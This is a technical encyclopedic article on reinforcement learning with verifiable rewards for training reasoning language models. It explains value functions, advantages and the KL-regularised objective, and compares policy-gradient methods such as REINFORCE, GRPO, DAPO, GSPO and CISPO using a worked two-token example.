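# Value-based and policy-gradient reinforcement learning for training reasoning models on verifiable rewards

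## What does a model learn when it is trained on answers that can be checked?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model generates a complete answer, including its reasoning. The program compares the final result with a known solution, or runs the model's code against a set of tests, and returns a score, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A learning algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make correct answers more probable. Developers apply the method mostly to mathematics and programming, where such checks are easy to run. It is the main technique behind reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

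The learning algorithms belong to two broad families. Policy-gradient methods make whole answers that scored well more likely and those that scored badly less likely. Value-based methods learn to estimate how promising each partial answer is, and derive the model's behaviour from that estimate. Both have a long history in games and robotics, but policy-gradient methods dominate the training of reasoning models, and researchers have left value-based ones largely unexplored there, as Yuan, Chen and colleagues observed in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025).

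Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second neural network, the reward model, scores answers by predicting which ones people prefer. In many reasoning tasks a program can check the outcome instead, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives this as one reason reinforcement learning became central to the systems of 2024 to 2026. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to use its chain of thought, the reasoning it produces before answering. Two months later *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly published training recipe, gave RLVR its name. The best-known demonstration came in January 2025 with *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its researchers took a pretrained model, skipped the usual stage of imitating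 human-written solutions, and rewarded only correct final answers and a prescribed format. They used GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares several answers to the same problem. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. In 2026 *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) described RLVR as a standard component of training pipelines, and *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) called it the dominant paradigm for training reasoning models.

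### Answer-writing as a decision problem

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, the actions available in each state, a rule for how an action leads from one state to the next, and rewards. Language generation fits this scheme closely. A model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The state $s$ is the prefix, meaning the prompt and all the tokens so far, and the action $a$ is the next token. The policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the model, which assigns a probability to each possible next token given the prefix. Transitions are deterministic because the new prefix is always the old one with the chosen token added at the end. One complete run from the prompt to the last token is a response, and the model receives a reward only when the response is complete.

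*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, requires a state to contain everything about the past that affects the future. A prefix meets this condition almost by definition, since it contains the whole history. It meets the condition less well for agents that browse the web or call tools. Zhang (2026) points out in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment, that the environment's replies to these agents are partly random and that the text may omit things that affect the outcome.

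*Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares this decision problem with Atari video games, a classic test bed for reinforcement learning algorithms. An Atari game can have random transitions and rewards in the middle of play, and a player can reach the same state by many routes or return to it. In the language problem, prefixes form a tree in which each has exactly one parent, so branches that begin with different tokens never meet again, and the score comes at the end. The language problem is simpler in these respects, but it is also far bigger, with more actions per step and many more steps. GPT-4, for example, has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, which would allow ten billion two-token continuations of a single prompt. Training is feasible because it starts from a pretrained model that already avoids nearly all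 of them.

He and colleagues also set the discount factor to 1, so a correct answer after 20,000 tokens earns as much as one after 200. *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Wachi, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2026) instead gives a reward at every step from the first correct solution onwards, which favours short solutions. With a single undiscounted score at the end, only the probability of success matters. The quality of the reasoning has no direct effect on the reward, so a faulty derivation that reaches the right number by chance earns 1, while a sound one with an error in the last line earns 0.

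### Values, advantages and a two-token example

Most reinforcement learning algorithms estimate value functions, which measure how much reward to expect from a given point. Let $r$ be the final score of a response. The value of a prefix under a policy $\pi$, and the action value of a token after that prefix, are

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,r \mid s\,], \qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,r \mid s, a\,].$$

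$V$ is the average final score when the policy continues from the prefix $s$. $Q$ is the average final score when the next token is $a$ and the policy continues from there. With scores of 1 and 0, both are probabilities of ending with a correct answer. The advantage is the difference between them,

$$\mathrm{Adv}^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s),$$

and it measures how much better a token is than the policy's average choice at that point.

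Values at neighbouring prefixes constrain one another through the Bellman equation. If $s'$ is the prefix that results from adding $a$ to $s$, then

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s)\,\bigl[\,r(s,a) + V^{\pi}(s')\,\bigr].$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is zero for every token except the last, and the value after the end of a response is zero. The value of a prefix is the average of the values one token later, weighted by how likely the policy is to choose each token. An estimate of $V$ that violates this equation is wrong for at least one prefix, even if nobody knows the true values.

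A problem with two-token responses illustrates these definitions. The first token is A or B, and the model picks each with probability 0.5. The second token is x, which makes the response correct, or y, which makes it wrong. The model picks x with probability 0.8 after A and 0.2 after B, so the action values of the first token are $Q(A) = 0.8$ and $Q(B) = 0.2$. The value at the start is $0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.5$. Subtracting this from the action values gives A an advantage of +0.3 and B an advantage of −0.3. For the second token, the value after A is 0.8, so x has an advantage of +0.2 and y has −0.8. The value after B is 0.2, so x has an advantage of +0.8 and y has −0.2.

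| Response | Probability | Reward | Advantage of first token | Advantage of second token | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A x | 0.4 | 1 | +0.3 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| A y | 0.1 | 0 | +0.3 | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| B x | 0.1 | 1 | −0.3 | +0.8 | +0.5 |
| B y | 0.4 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.5 |

In every row, the advantages add up to the reward minus the value at the start. This holds for responses of any length because transitions are deterministic, so each token's advantage is the change in value it causes, and the intermediate values cancel in the sum. Exact advantages therefore divide the difference between the final score and the expected score among the tokens that caused it.

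These numbers describe the current policy, and they change as it learns. Suppose the model came to choose x every time, whatever the first token. Then $Q(A)$ and $Q(B)$ would both equal 1, and the advantage of A over B would vanish. A is the better opening only because of what this particular model tends to do next. For the best possible policy the average in the Bellman equation becomes a maximum,

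$$V^{*}(s) = \max_{a}\,\bigl[\,r(s,a) + V^{*}(s')\,\bigr],$$

and in the example $V^{*}$ is 1 at the start, after A and after B. Some methods estimate the values of the current policy and others aim directly at the optimal ones, so two correct estimates of "the value" of the same prefix can differ widely.

### Reward, minus a penalty for drifting

Maximising the expected score alone can pull a model a long way from the fluent text of its pretraining. Many training runs therefore add a penalty. They keep a frozen copy of a model, the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and maximise the KL-regularised objective, which Yuan and colleagues write as

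$$J_{\beta}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,r\,] - \beta\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau)}\right].$$

The symbol $\tau$ stands for a whole response, and $\pi(\tau)$ for the probability that the policy generates it. The second expectation is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the policy and the reference model assign the same probabilities and grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that are unlikely under the reference model. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty. Since the probability of a response is a product over its tokens, the logarithm turns the penalty into a sum with one term per token. *Tulu 3* uses the same objective.

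A moderate penalty favours policies that keep several correct responses, as the two-token problem shows with the original model as the reference. A policy that always produces "A x" scores 1 and has a divergence of $\log(1/0.4) \approx 0.92$. A policy that keeps both correct responses in their original proportions, "A x" 80% of the time and "B x" 20%, also scores 1, but its divergence is only $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. At $\beta = 0.1$, subtracting $\beta$ times the divergence leaves scores of about 0.91 and 0.93, compared with 0.5 for the unchanged model. A heavy penalty discourages learning, since at $\beta = 1$ both trained policies fall below 0.5.

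Methods differ in how they use the penalty. *DeepSeek-R1* sets $\beta$ to 0.001, which would subtract less than a thousandth of a point in the two-token problem, although the penalty adds up over thousands of tokens. It also replaces the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. The method of He and colleagues has no explicit penalty. When a penalty is used, it also enters the value functions, which are then called soft values.

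### Three families of algorithm

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, sorts algorithms by what they learn. Value-based methods learn $Q$ and obtain the policy from it, for instance by always taking the token with the highest action value. The classic example is Q-learning. After each step it moves the estimate for the chosen action towards a target:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\Bigl[\,r(s,a) + \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\Bigr],$$

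where $\eta$ is a small step size. The target contains another estimate, the best action value one step later, and this practice has the name bootstrapping. Suppose all estimates in the two-token problem start at zero and the model produces "A x". The estimate for x after A rises towards 1. The next time the model picks A, the estimate for A rises as well, even if the response then ends in y, because the target looks at the best continuation and ignores the one that occurred. For the same reason Q-learning is off-policy: it can learn from responses that an older or quite different model generated.

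Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly and don't need to estimate the value of any prefix. They treat the expected score as a function of the model's weights and change the weights in the direction that increases it. In the example, if $p$ is the probability of opening with A, the expected score is $0.8p + 0.2(1-p) = 0.2 + 0.6p$, so increasing $p$ raises the score. In actual training this formula isn't available, so these methods estimate the gradient from sampled responses. The basic versions are on-policy, which means the samples must come from the current model.

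Actor-critic methods are policy-gradient methods that also train a separate network, the critic, to estimate $V$. The algorithm subtracts this estimate from the reward as a baseline, which makes the slope estimates less noisy. The usual example for language models is PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), which *Tulu 3* used. Actor-critic methods learn a value function but are not value-based, because the policy is separate from the critic, which influences updates during training but isn't used when the finished model generates text. In a value-based method, the estimate of $Q$ determines the policy, so errors in $Q$ directly affect the model's behaviour.

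According to Murphy, policy-gradient methods provably converge to a local optimum for many common kinds of policy, but their gradient estimates can be so noisy that learning is slow, while Q-learning may diverge when a neural network replaces the table of values. These findings are about reinforcement learning in general. Both weaknesses may matter less in the tree of prefixes, a special case with deterministic transitions and a single reward.

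### One score for thousands of tokens

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which tokens caused the final reward. It arises even in the two-token example. One response in ten is "B x", which succeeds despite a poor first token, and one in ten is "A y", which fails despite a good one. An algorithm that uses only the final score will reinforce B in the first case and penalize A in the second, so a fifth of all responses give the wrong signal about the first token. With a hundred samples, the correct signals largely outweigh the wrong ones, since about 40 of the 50 responses that start with A succeed, compared with about 10 of the 50 that start with B.

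Real responses are much longer. Zhang puts them at about 500 tokens for school-level problems and 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition mathematics, with a single score at the end. Toby Ord, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), measured how little information this score provides. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit, and only when the model succeeds half the time, as in the two-token problem. At a success rate of 1%, it carries about 0.08 bits. Spread over a response of 10,000 tokens or more, this is less than 0.0001 bits per token. Ordinary pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token of existing text, offers roughly 3 bits per token even late in the process. Ord stresses that these figures are upper limits and that the model may learn less in both cases.

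An experiment in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* is consistent with the low figure. The researchers trained a model of 8 billion parameters on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 responses to each, which yields at most 320,000 bits, or one per response. Freezing the model and training only a small add-on of 3 million parameters worked as well as training all the weights. This does not prove that scarce information is the reason, because a small add-on might also suffice if a pretrained model needs only a slight change to reason well. By the same count, the 5.3 million responses behind DeepSeek's first reasoning model supplied at most 5.3 million bits.

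*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an avowedly speculative essay, argues that training on a one-bit reward works because that bit is about solving the problem at hand, while most of what pretraining teaches about the next token is irrelevant to the problem and amounts to noise. The essay cites experience that repeatedly fine-tuning a model on its own successful responses improves it less than policy gradients do, even though fine-tuning gives a learning signal at every token. It also argues that a few relevant bits can improve a model that already succeeds occasionally, but can't create an ability the model lacks entirely. A model that never produces a correct response gets the same score every time, so it has nothing to learn from.

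Even when a pass-or-fail score measures the right thing, it doesn't show which part of the response led to the success or failure. If the exact value of every prefix were known, each token's advantage could be found by subtracting the value before the token from the value after it. The textbook way to find a prefix's value is to visit it many times and average the scores that follow, but when responses run to thousands of tokens, a training run will hardly ever reach the same long prefix twice. It can instead generate many new continuations from a chosen prefix, which takes a lot of compute, or train a network to estimate the value from similar prefixes, which introduces errors of its own. It can also skip estimating values within the response and give every token the same credit.

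## How do policy-gradient methods spread one final score over thousands of tokens?

The policy-gradient methods most common in reasoning training give every token of a response the same credit, computed from the final score. A correct response to a hard problem usually contains filler and false starts as well as the steps that solved it, and training reinforces all of them. The updates still push the model toward higher scores on average, but they are noisy, and many newer methods try to reduce the noise or fix the side effects of earlier attempts to do so.

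### From a score to a gradient

The simplest policy-gradient method is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. It maximises the expected score $J(\theta) = \sum_{\tau} \pi_\theta(\tau)\,r(\tau)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and the sum runs over all possible responses $\tau$ to a prompt. The gradient $\nabla J$ is the change in the weights that raises the expected score fastest. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi\,\nabla \log \pi$,

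$$\nabla J = \sum_{\tau} r(\tau)\,\nabla \pi_\theta(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\bigl[\,r(\tau)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(\tau)\,\bigr] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Bigl[\,r(\tau) \sum_{t} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Bigr].$$

The last step splits the logarithm into one term per token, as in the KL penalty. Averaging the expression in the last brackets over a sample of responses estimates the gradient. The term $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction that makes token $a_t$ more probable, and every token's term is multiplied by the same score, $r$. Because the score is used only as a multiplier, the answer checker can be any program that returns a number.

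With scores of 1 and 0, this rule reinforces correct responses and ignores wrong ones. Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the score lets wrong responses count too, and it leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, give the short proof. For any prefix $s$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\bigl[\,b(s)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\bigr] = b(s) \sum_{a} \nabla \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla 1 = 0,$$

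because the probabilities of all possible next tokens always add up to 1. The baseline may depend on the prompt and the prefix, as long as it doesn't depend on the token that follows.

The two-token problem shows the benefit of a baseline. If a single adjustable weight, the log-odds of A against B, controls the first token, the true gradient for this weight is 0.15. Without a baseline, one sampled response gives an estimate of 0.5 ("A x"), −0.5 ("B x") or 0 (the two wrong responses). The estimates average 0.15, with a standard deviation of 0.32. With a baseline of 0.5, "A x" and "B y" give 0.25 and the other two give −0.25. The average is still 0.15, but the standard deviation falls to 0.20.

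### Why equal credit is right on average

With that baseline, a correct response pushes each of its tokens up by 0.5, and a wrong one pushes each down by 0.5. The wrong response "A y" therefore pushes A down, although A is the better opening. But 80% of the responses that open with A are correct, so the average push on A is $0.8 \times 0.5 - 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.3$, which is its true advantage. The same calculation for B gives −0.3.

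For later tokens, the average push can differ from the advantage. After A, the token x always leads to success, so it gets a push of +0.5, but its advantage is only +0.2. The token y gets a push of −0.5, and its advantage is −0.8. Both pushes exceed the advantages by 0.3 because choosing A had already raised the value from 0.5 to 0.8. This excess is the same for every token that could follow A, so it acts as a baseline and doesn't change the expected gradient. In a response of any length, the average push on a token equals its advantage plus the value of its prefix minus the value at the start.

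*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) describes uniform credit as a "fundamental credit assignment failure", yet also calls the method exact for single-turn responses. Both can be true because a single response can't show which of its tokens mattered, but the average over many responses can. The paper also argues that a bias appears when an agent earns rewards at several turns, since later tokens then get credit for rewards already received. This bias is in the estimated advantage and doesn't change the expected gradient. The earlier rewards don't depend on the later tokens, so by the baseline proof they only add noise.

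### How noise depends on length and sample size

*Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) splits each token's update into the token's own contribution and the contributions of all the other tokens, which act as noise. In "A y", the push of −0.5 on A is the sum of A's own contribution, +0.3, and y's, −0.8. If each token were weighted by its exact advantage, all four responses would give the same estimate for the first token, 0.15, without noise.

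In a long response, a token's own contribution to the score is much smaller than the combined contribution of the other tokens. The advantages along a response are uncorrelated, so their mean squares add up to the variance of the final score, which is at most 0.25. In the two-token problem, the first token accounts for 0.09 of the variance and the second for 0.16. If 10,000 tokens contributed equally to a variance of 0.25, a typical advantage would be about 0.005, but each token would still get a push of 0.5, a hundred times as large. In real responses, a few decisive tokens probably have much larger advantages than the rest.

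When all tokens share one advantage, the update multiplies that advantage by a sum of one term per token, and the variance of this sum grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens. *SPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) states that the variance doesn't depend on length in this case, but this is true only of the advantage itself. *Think, then Score* (2026), which concerns models that grade videos, cites measurements in which gradient variance rose with response length.

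Averaging over $N$ independent responses divides the variance by $N$. In the two-token problem, 16 responses reduce the standard deviation from 0.20 to 0.05, which is a third of the true gradient. Other things equal, if responses are ten times as long, it takes ten times as many of them to get the same precision. Training runs use large samples. For example, *DAPO* (2025), an openly published recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, draws 16 responses to each of 512 prompts in every round, or 8,192 in total.

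More responses to the same prompt may bring diminishing returns. Mishra and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school mathematics with 2, 4 or 8 responses per prompt. The model learned faster with more responses, but at every group size the gradients of the individual responses lay mostly along about two directions, so the additional responses mainly refined the same estimate.

To reduce the noise at its source, a method would have to give different tokens different credit. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that uniform credit dilutes the signal at decisive tokens, and cites evidence that updating only the minority of tokens where the model is least certain works at least as well as updating all of them. *Skip-Connected Rollouts for Mid-Trajectory Rewards in GRPO* (2026) warns that finer credit can itself cause instability, which may outweigh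 the benefit over a long training run.

### The group as its own baseline

The best simple baseline is close to the prompt's success rate, which can be estimated from the model's other responses to the same prompt. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) generates several responses and compares each one's score with the mean of the others. Leaving out the response's own score keeps the baseline independent of that response, so the gradient estimate is unbiased. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer et al., 2024) applied RLOO to language models trained on human preferences, treating the whole response as a single action because only the complete response earns a reward.

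GRPO takes the mean of the whole group instead. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it to avoid training PPO's critic, which is usually about as large as the model itself. For each question it generated 64 responses. If a group has $G$ responses with scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$, every token in response $i$ gets the advantage

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Adv}}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

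Including a response's own score in the mean does little harm. Liu and colleagues show that the numerator, the response's score minus the group mean, equals the RLOO advantage multiplied by $(G-1)/G$, where $G$ is the group size. With a group of eight, the gradient therefore points in the right direction but is seven-eighths as long as RLOO's.

Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect. The table gives the advantages in a group of eight, first with only the mean subtracted and then also divided by the standard deviation.

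| Correct out of 8 | Mean subtracted: right / wrong | GRPO: right / wrong | Weight of the group: mean subtracted | Weight of the group: GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none / 0 | none / 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.88 / −0.13 | +2.65 / −0.38 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 4 | +0.50 / −0.50 | +1.00 / −1.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.13 / −0.88 | +0.38 / −2.65 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 / none | 0 / none | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns follow from an identity in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026). When $k$ of the $G$ responses are correct, a GRPO step equals the difference between the average gradients of the correct and wrong responses, multiplied by the standard deviation of the scores, $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the multiplier is the standard deviation squared.

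Liu and colleagues call the effect of the division a difficulty bias because it gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always or almost never solves. The division raises the weight of a group that splits 7–1 from 44% to 66% of an evenly split group's weight, so the even group still counts for more. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, states that the 7–1 group ends up with more influence, but this is true only of the odd response out, whose advantage reaches 2.65 in size. Dr. GRPO, the variant that Liu and colleagues propose, removes the bias by dropping the division.

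### When every response gets the same score

If all the responses in a group are right, or all are wrong, every score equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The model learns nothing from the group, although generating it took as much compute as any other. A model that solves a problem 90% of the time gets every response right in 43% of groups of eight. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight contain no correct response, as do 53% of groups of 64.

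These empty groups don't bias the gradient, because they are part of the average and the mixed groups from the same prompt make up for them. As Mishra and colleagues point out, this creates a kind of automatic curriculum, in which most of the learning comes from problems at the edge of the model's ability. However, the empty groups waste computation and add noise. *DAPO* reports that the share of prompts with only correct responses kept rising during training, so fewer prompts in each batch contributed to the gradient. Its dynamic sampling method discards the uniform groups and keeps generating until the batch is full of mixed ones. The discarded groups had no effect on the gradient, so removing them doesn't change the balance between prompts. Dynamic sampling requires generating more responses, but in *DAPO*'s experiment the model reached the same accuracy sooner.

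### Importance ratios and clipping

REINFORCE is on-policy, but generating new responses for every update is slow, so developers often split a large batch into parts and update the model after each part. From the second update on, the responses come from a slightly older policy $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$. GRPO takes its correction from PPO, and multiplies each token's advantage by the importance ratio

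$$w_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})}.$$

If the current model is twice as likely as the old one to choose a token, the token is half as common in the old responses as it would be in new ones, so it counts double. *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) notes that this token ratio corrects for the choice of the next token after a given prefix, but not for how often the prefix itself occurs. A full correction would multiply the ratios of all the tokens in the response, but such products are unmanageable. If every ratio were 1.001, the product over 10,000 tokens would be about 22,000.

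GRPO also limits how far a batch can move the policy. Apart from the KL penalty, the objective it maximises contains one term for each token,

$$m_{i,t} = \min\Bigl(w_{i,t}\,\widehat{\mathrm{Adv}}_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(w_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\widehat{\mathrm{Adv}}_i\Bigr),$$

where the clip function replaces a ratio outside the range by the nearest end of it. GRPO averages these terms over the $T_i$ tokens of response $i$, which gives each term a factor of $1/T_i$, and then averages the results over the group. With the usual $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token in a correct response stops contributing once its probability has risen 20% above its old value, because the objective is flat from there on. A token in a wrong response stops contributing once its probability has fallen by 20%. The minimum makes the limit one-sided, so a token that has moved in the wrong direction still gets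 a gradient.

How much the ratio and the clip matter depends on how many updates are made from each batch. *DeepSeekMath* made only one, so every ratio was 1 and the clip had no effect. Ahmadian and colleagues found that clipping affected less than 5% of the loss in their preference training, and that removing it made no meaningful difference. Reasoning runs often make more updates per batch. *DAPO*, for example, makes 16 per round. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that training collapsed with four updates per batch and stabilised when new responses were generated for every update.

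The importance sampling ratio can also distort credit. *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* (2025) points out that in a correct response, tokens whose probability has risen get more weight than tokens whose probability has lagged, so the next update widens the gap between their probabilities.

### Repairs to GRPO

One fault is the factor $1/T_i$, which averages over the tokens of each response. Every token in a wrong response of 10,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a wrong response of 1,000, so the model can reduce the penalty per token by making wrong responses longer. Among correct responses, the same factor favours short ones. Dr. GRPO replaces $T_i$ with a constant. When Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on a model of 1.5 billion parameters, responses under GRPO kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO curbed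 this growth and made wrong answers much shorter, with similar accuracy. Part of the lengthening that researchers had attributed to deeper reasoning may therefore come from the formula. Liu and colleagues found the same averaging in five popular open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's original objective doesn't contain it. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the effect as minor in GRPO because the contributions of correct and wrong responses roughly balance.

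DAPO addresses the length problem by averaging over all the tokens in a group at once, so that each token counts equally, however long its response. It also raises the upper clip limit from 0.2 to 0.28, because the usual limit restricts how much rare tokens can gain in probability. At 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, whereas one at 0.9 is unrestricted because its ceiling of 1.08 is above 1. With the lower limit, the model's responses to a prompt soon became nearly identical. Scoring responses that hit the length limit as failures penalizes sound reasoning that ran long, so DAPO phases in a penalty as responses approach that limit.

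The recipe's developers added these changes to GRPO one after another, training an open 32-billion-parameter model and testing it on AIME 2024. Accuracy rose from 30% to 36% when they ignored cut-off responses, to 38% with the higher clip limit, to 41% with the gradual length penalty, to 42% with token-level averaging, and to 50% with dynamic sampling. Their order may affect how large each gain looks, but the total gain of 20 percentage points shows that details of the update can matter a great deal under uniform credit.

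GSPO (Group Sequence Policy Optimization), from Alibaba's Qwen team, targets noise in the token ratios. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that a ratio based on one sampled token can't correct a whole distribution, and that the resulting noise builds up over long responses until training collapses. They saw the worst of it in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks. After a single update, about 10% of the subnetworks active for the same response had changed, and the token ratios jumped with them. GSPO uses one ratio per response, the geometric mean of its token ratios,

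$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(\tau_i)}\right)^{1/T_i},$$

and clips whole responses. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains, the root puts responses of different lengths on the same scale. The permitted range is tiny, from 0.0003 below 1 to 0.0004 above it. GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO and still learned faster, and Alibaba used it to train its Qwen3 models.

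GSPO may work because its clipping excludes responses that have drifted too far, which is not the reason its developers give. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) trained a mixture-of-experts model with GSPO's clipping, once with the ratios as weights and once without them, and the learning curves mostly overlapped. Weighting by the ratios would make little difference anyway, because they are so close to 1.

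CISPO (Clipped IS-weight Policy Optimization), developed by the Chinese company MiniMax, caps the ratio but keeps it as a fixed weight on $\nabla \log \pi$, so every token still contributes. The cap introduces a slight bias. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that clipping removed words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck", which often mark a turn in the reasoning. The original model rarely produced these words, so their ratios rose sharply after the first update on a batch, and clipping excluded them from the remaining 15 updates. DAPO's higher limit didn't help enough. On the same 32-billion-parameter model that DAPO used, CISPO matched DAPO's accuracy on AIME 2024 in half as many steps.

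GSPO improved on GRPO by discarding far more tokens, and CISPO improved on it by discarding none. Neither paper compared its method with the other's, and their experiments used different models and different numbers of updates per batch, so the results don't show which tokens a policy-gradient method should discard.

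## How can a language model's own logits act as a value function?

A value-based method needs an estimate of how good each prefix is. Under the KL-regularised objective, a language model can provide this estimate without extra parameters. The best policy and its value function determine each other so closely that the logits, the raw scores the model already computes for every possible next token, can represent both. *Q-SFT* (2024), which proposes a training method for dialogue and other multi-turn tasks, notes that earlier work instead added value heads, extra output layers whose weights are learned from scratch.

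### The optimum of the KL-regularised objective

Exactly one policy maximises this objective. This policy, $\pi_\beta$, takes each response's probability under the reference model, multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and normalises:

$$\pi_\beta(\tau) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\bigl[e^{r(\tau)/\beta}\bigr].$$

Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, give a short proof for problems with a single action, and a whole response can count as one action. By the definition of $\pi_\beta$, the divergence of any policy $\pi$ from it is

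$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau)} - \frac{r(\tau)}{\beta} + \log Z\right].$$

Multiplying by $\beta$ and rearranging gives

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta).$$

Only the last term depends on $\pi$. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so $\pi_\beta$ is the unique optimum and its penalised score is $\beta \log Z$.

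With scores of 1 and 0, this solution multiplies the odds of success by $e^{1/\beta}$. The relative probabilities among correct responses stay the same, as do those among wrong responses. In the two-token problem with $\beta = 1$, the odds rise from 1 to 2.72, the success rate rises from 50% to 73%, and the penalised score is 0.620. At $\beta = 0.1$, almost every response is correct.

### The soft value of a prefix

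The formula assigns probabilities to whole responses, but a model chooses one token at a time, and $Z$ sums over far too many responses to compute. The solution becomes more useful when it describes prefixes. The soft value of a prefix $s$ is the same quantity as $\beta \log Z$, limited to responses that continue from $s$:

$$V_\beta(s) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\bigl[e^{r/\beta} \mid s\bigr].$$

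This is the best penalised score any policy can achieve from $s$, although the expectation is over the reference model only. If the reference model succeeds from $s$ with probability $p$, the soft value is $\beta \log(1 - p + p\,e^{1/\beta})$. For the two-token problem with $\beta = 1$, the soft value is $\log(0.5e + 0.5) = 0.620$ at the start, $\log(0.8e + 0.2) = 0.865$ after A and $\log(0.2e + 0.8) = 0.295$ after B.

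Let $Q_\beta(s,a) = r(s,a) + V_\beta(s')$ be the soft action value of a token. The optimal policy chooses each token in proportion to the combined weight of all responses that pass through it, which means

$$\pi_\beta(a \mid s) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)\,e^{(Q_\beta(s,a) - V_\beta(s))/\beta}, \qquad \beta \log \frac{\pi_\beta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)} = Q_\beta(s,a) - V_\beta(s).$$

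The right-hand side of the second equation is the soft advantage, so comparing the optimal policy with the reference model shows how much each token helps. For example, the optimal probability of A is $0.5 \times e^{0.865 - 0.620} = 0.639$.

| Response | Probability under reference | Probability under optimum | Soft advantage of first token | Soft advantage of second token | Reward minus their sum |
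|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A x | 0.4 | 0.585 | +0.245 | +0.135 | 0.620 |
| A y | 0.1 | 0.054 | +0.245 | −0.865 | 0.620 |
| B x | 0.1 | 0.146 | −0.325 | +0.705 | 0.620 |
| B y | 0.4 | 0.215 | −0.325 | −0.295 | 0.620 |

As with ordinary advantages, the soft advantages add up to the reward minus the value at the start.

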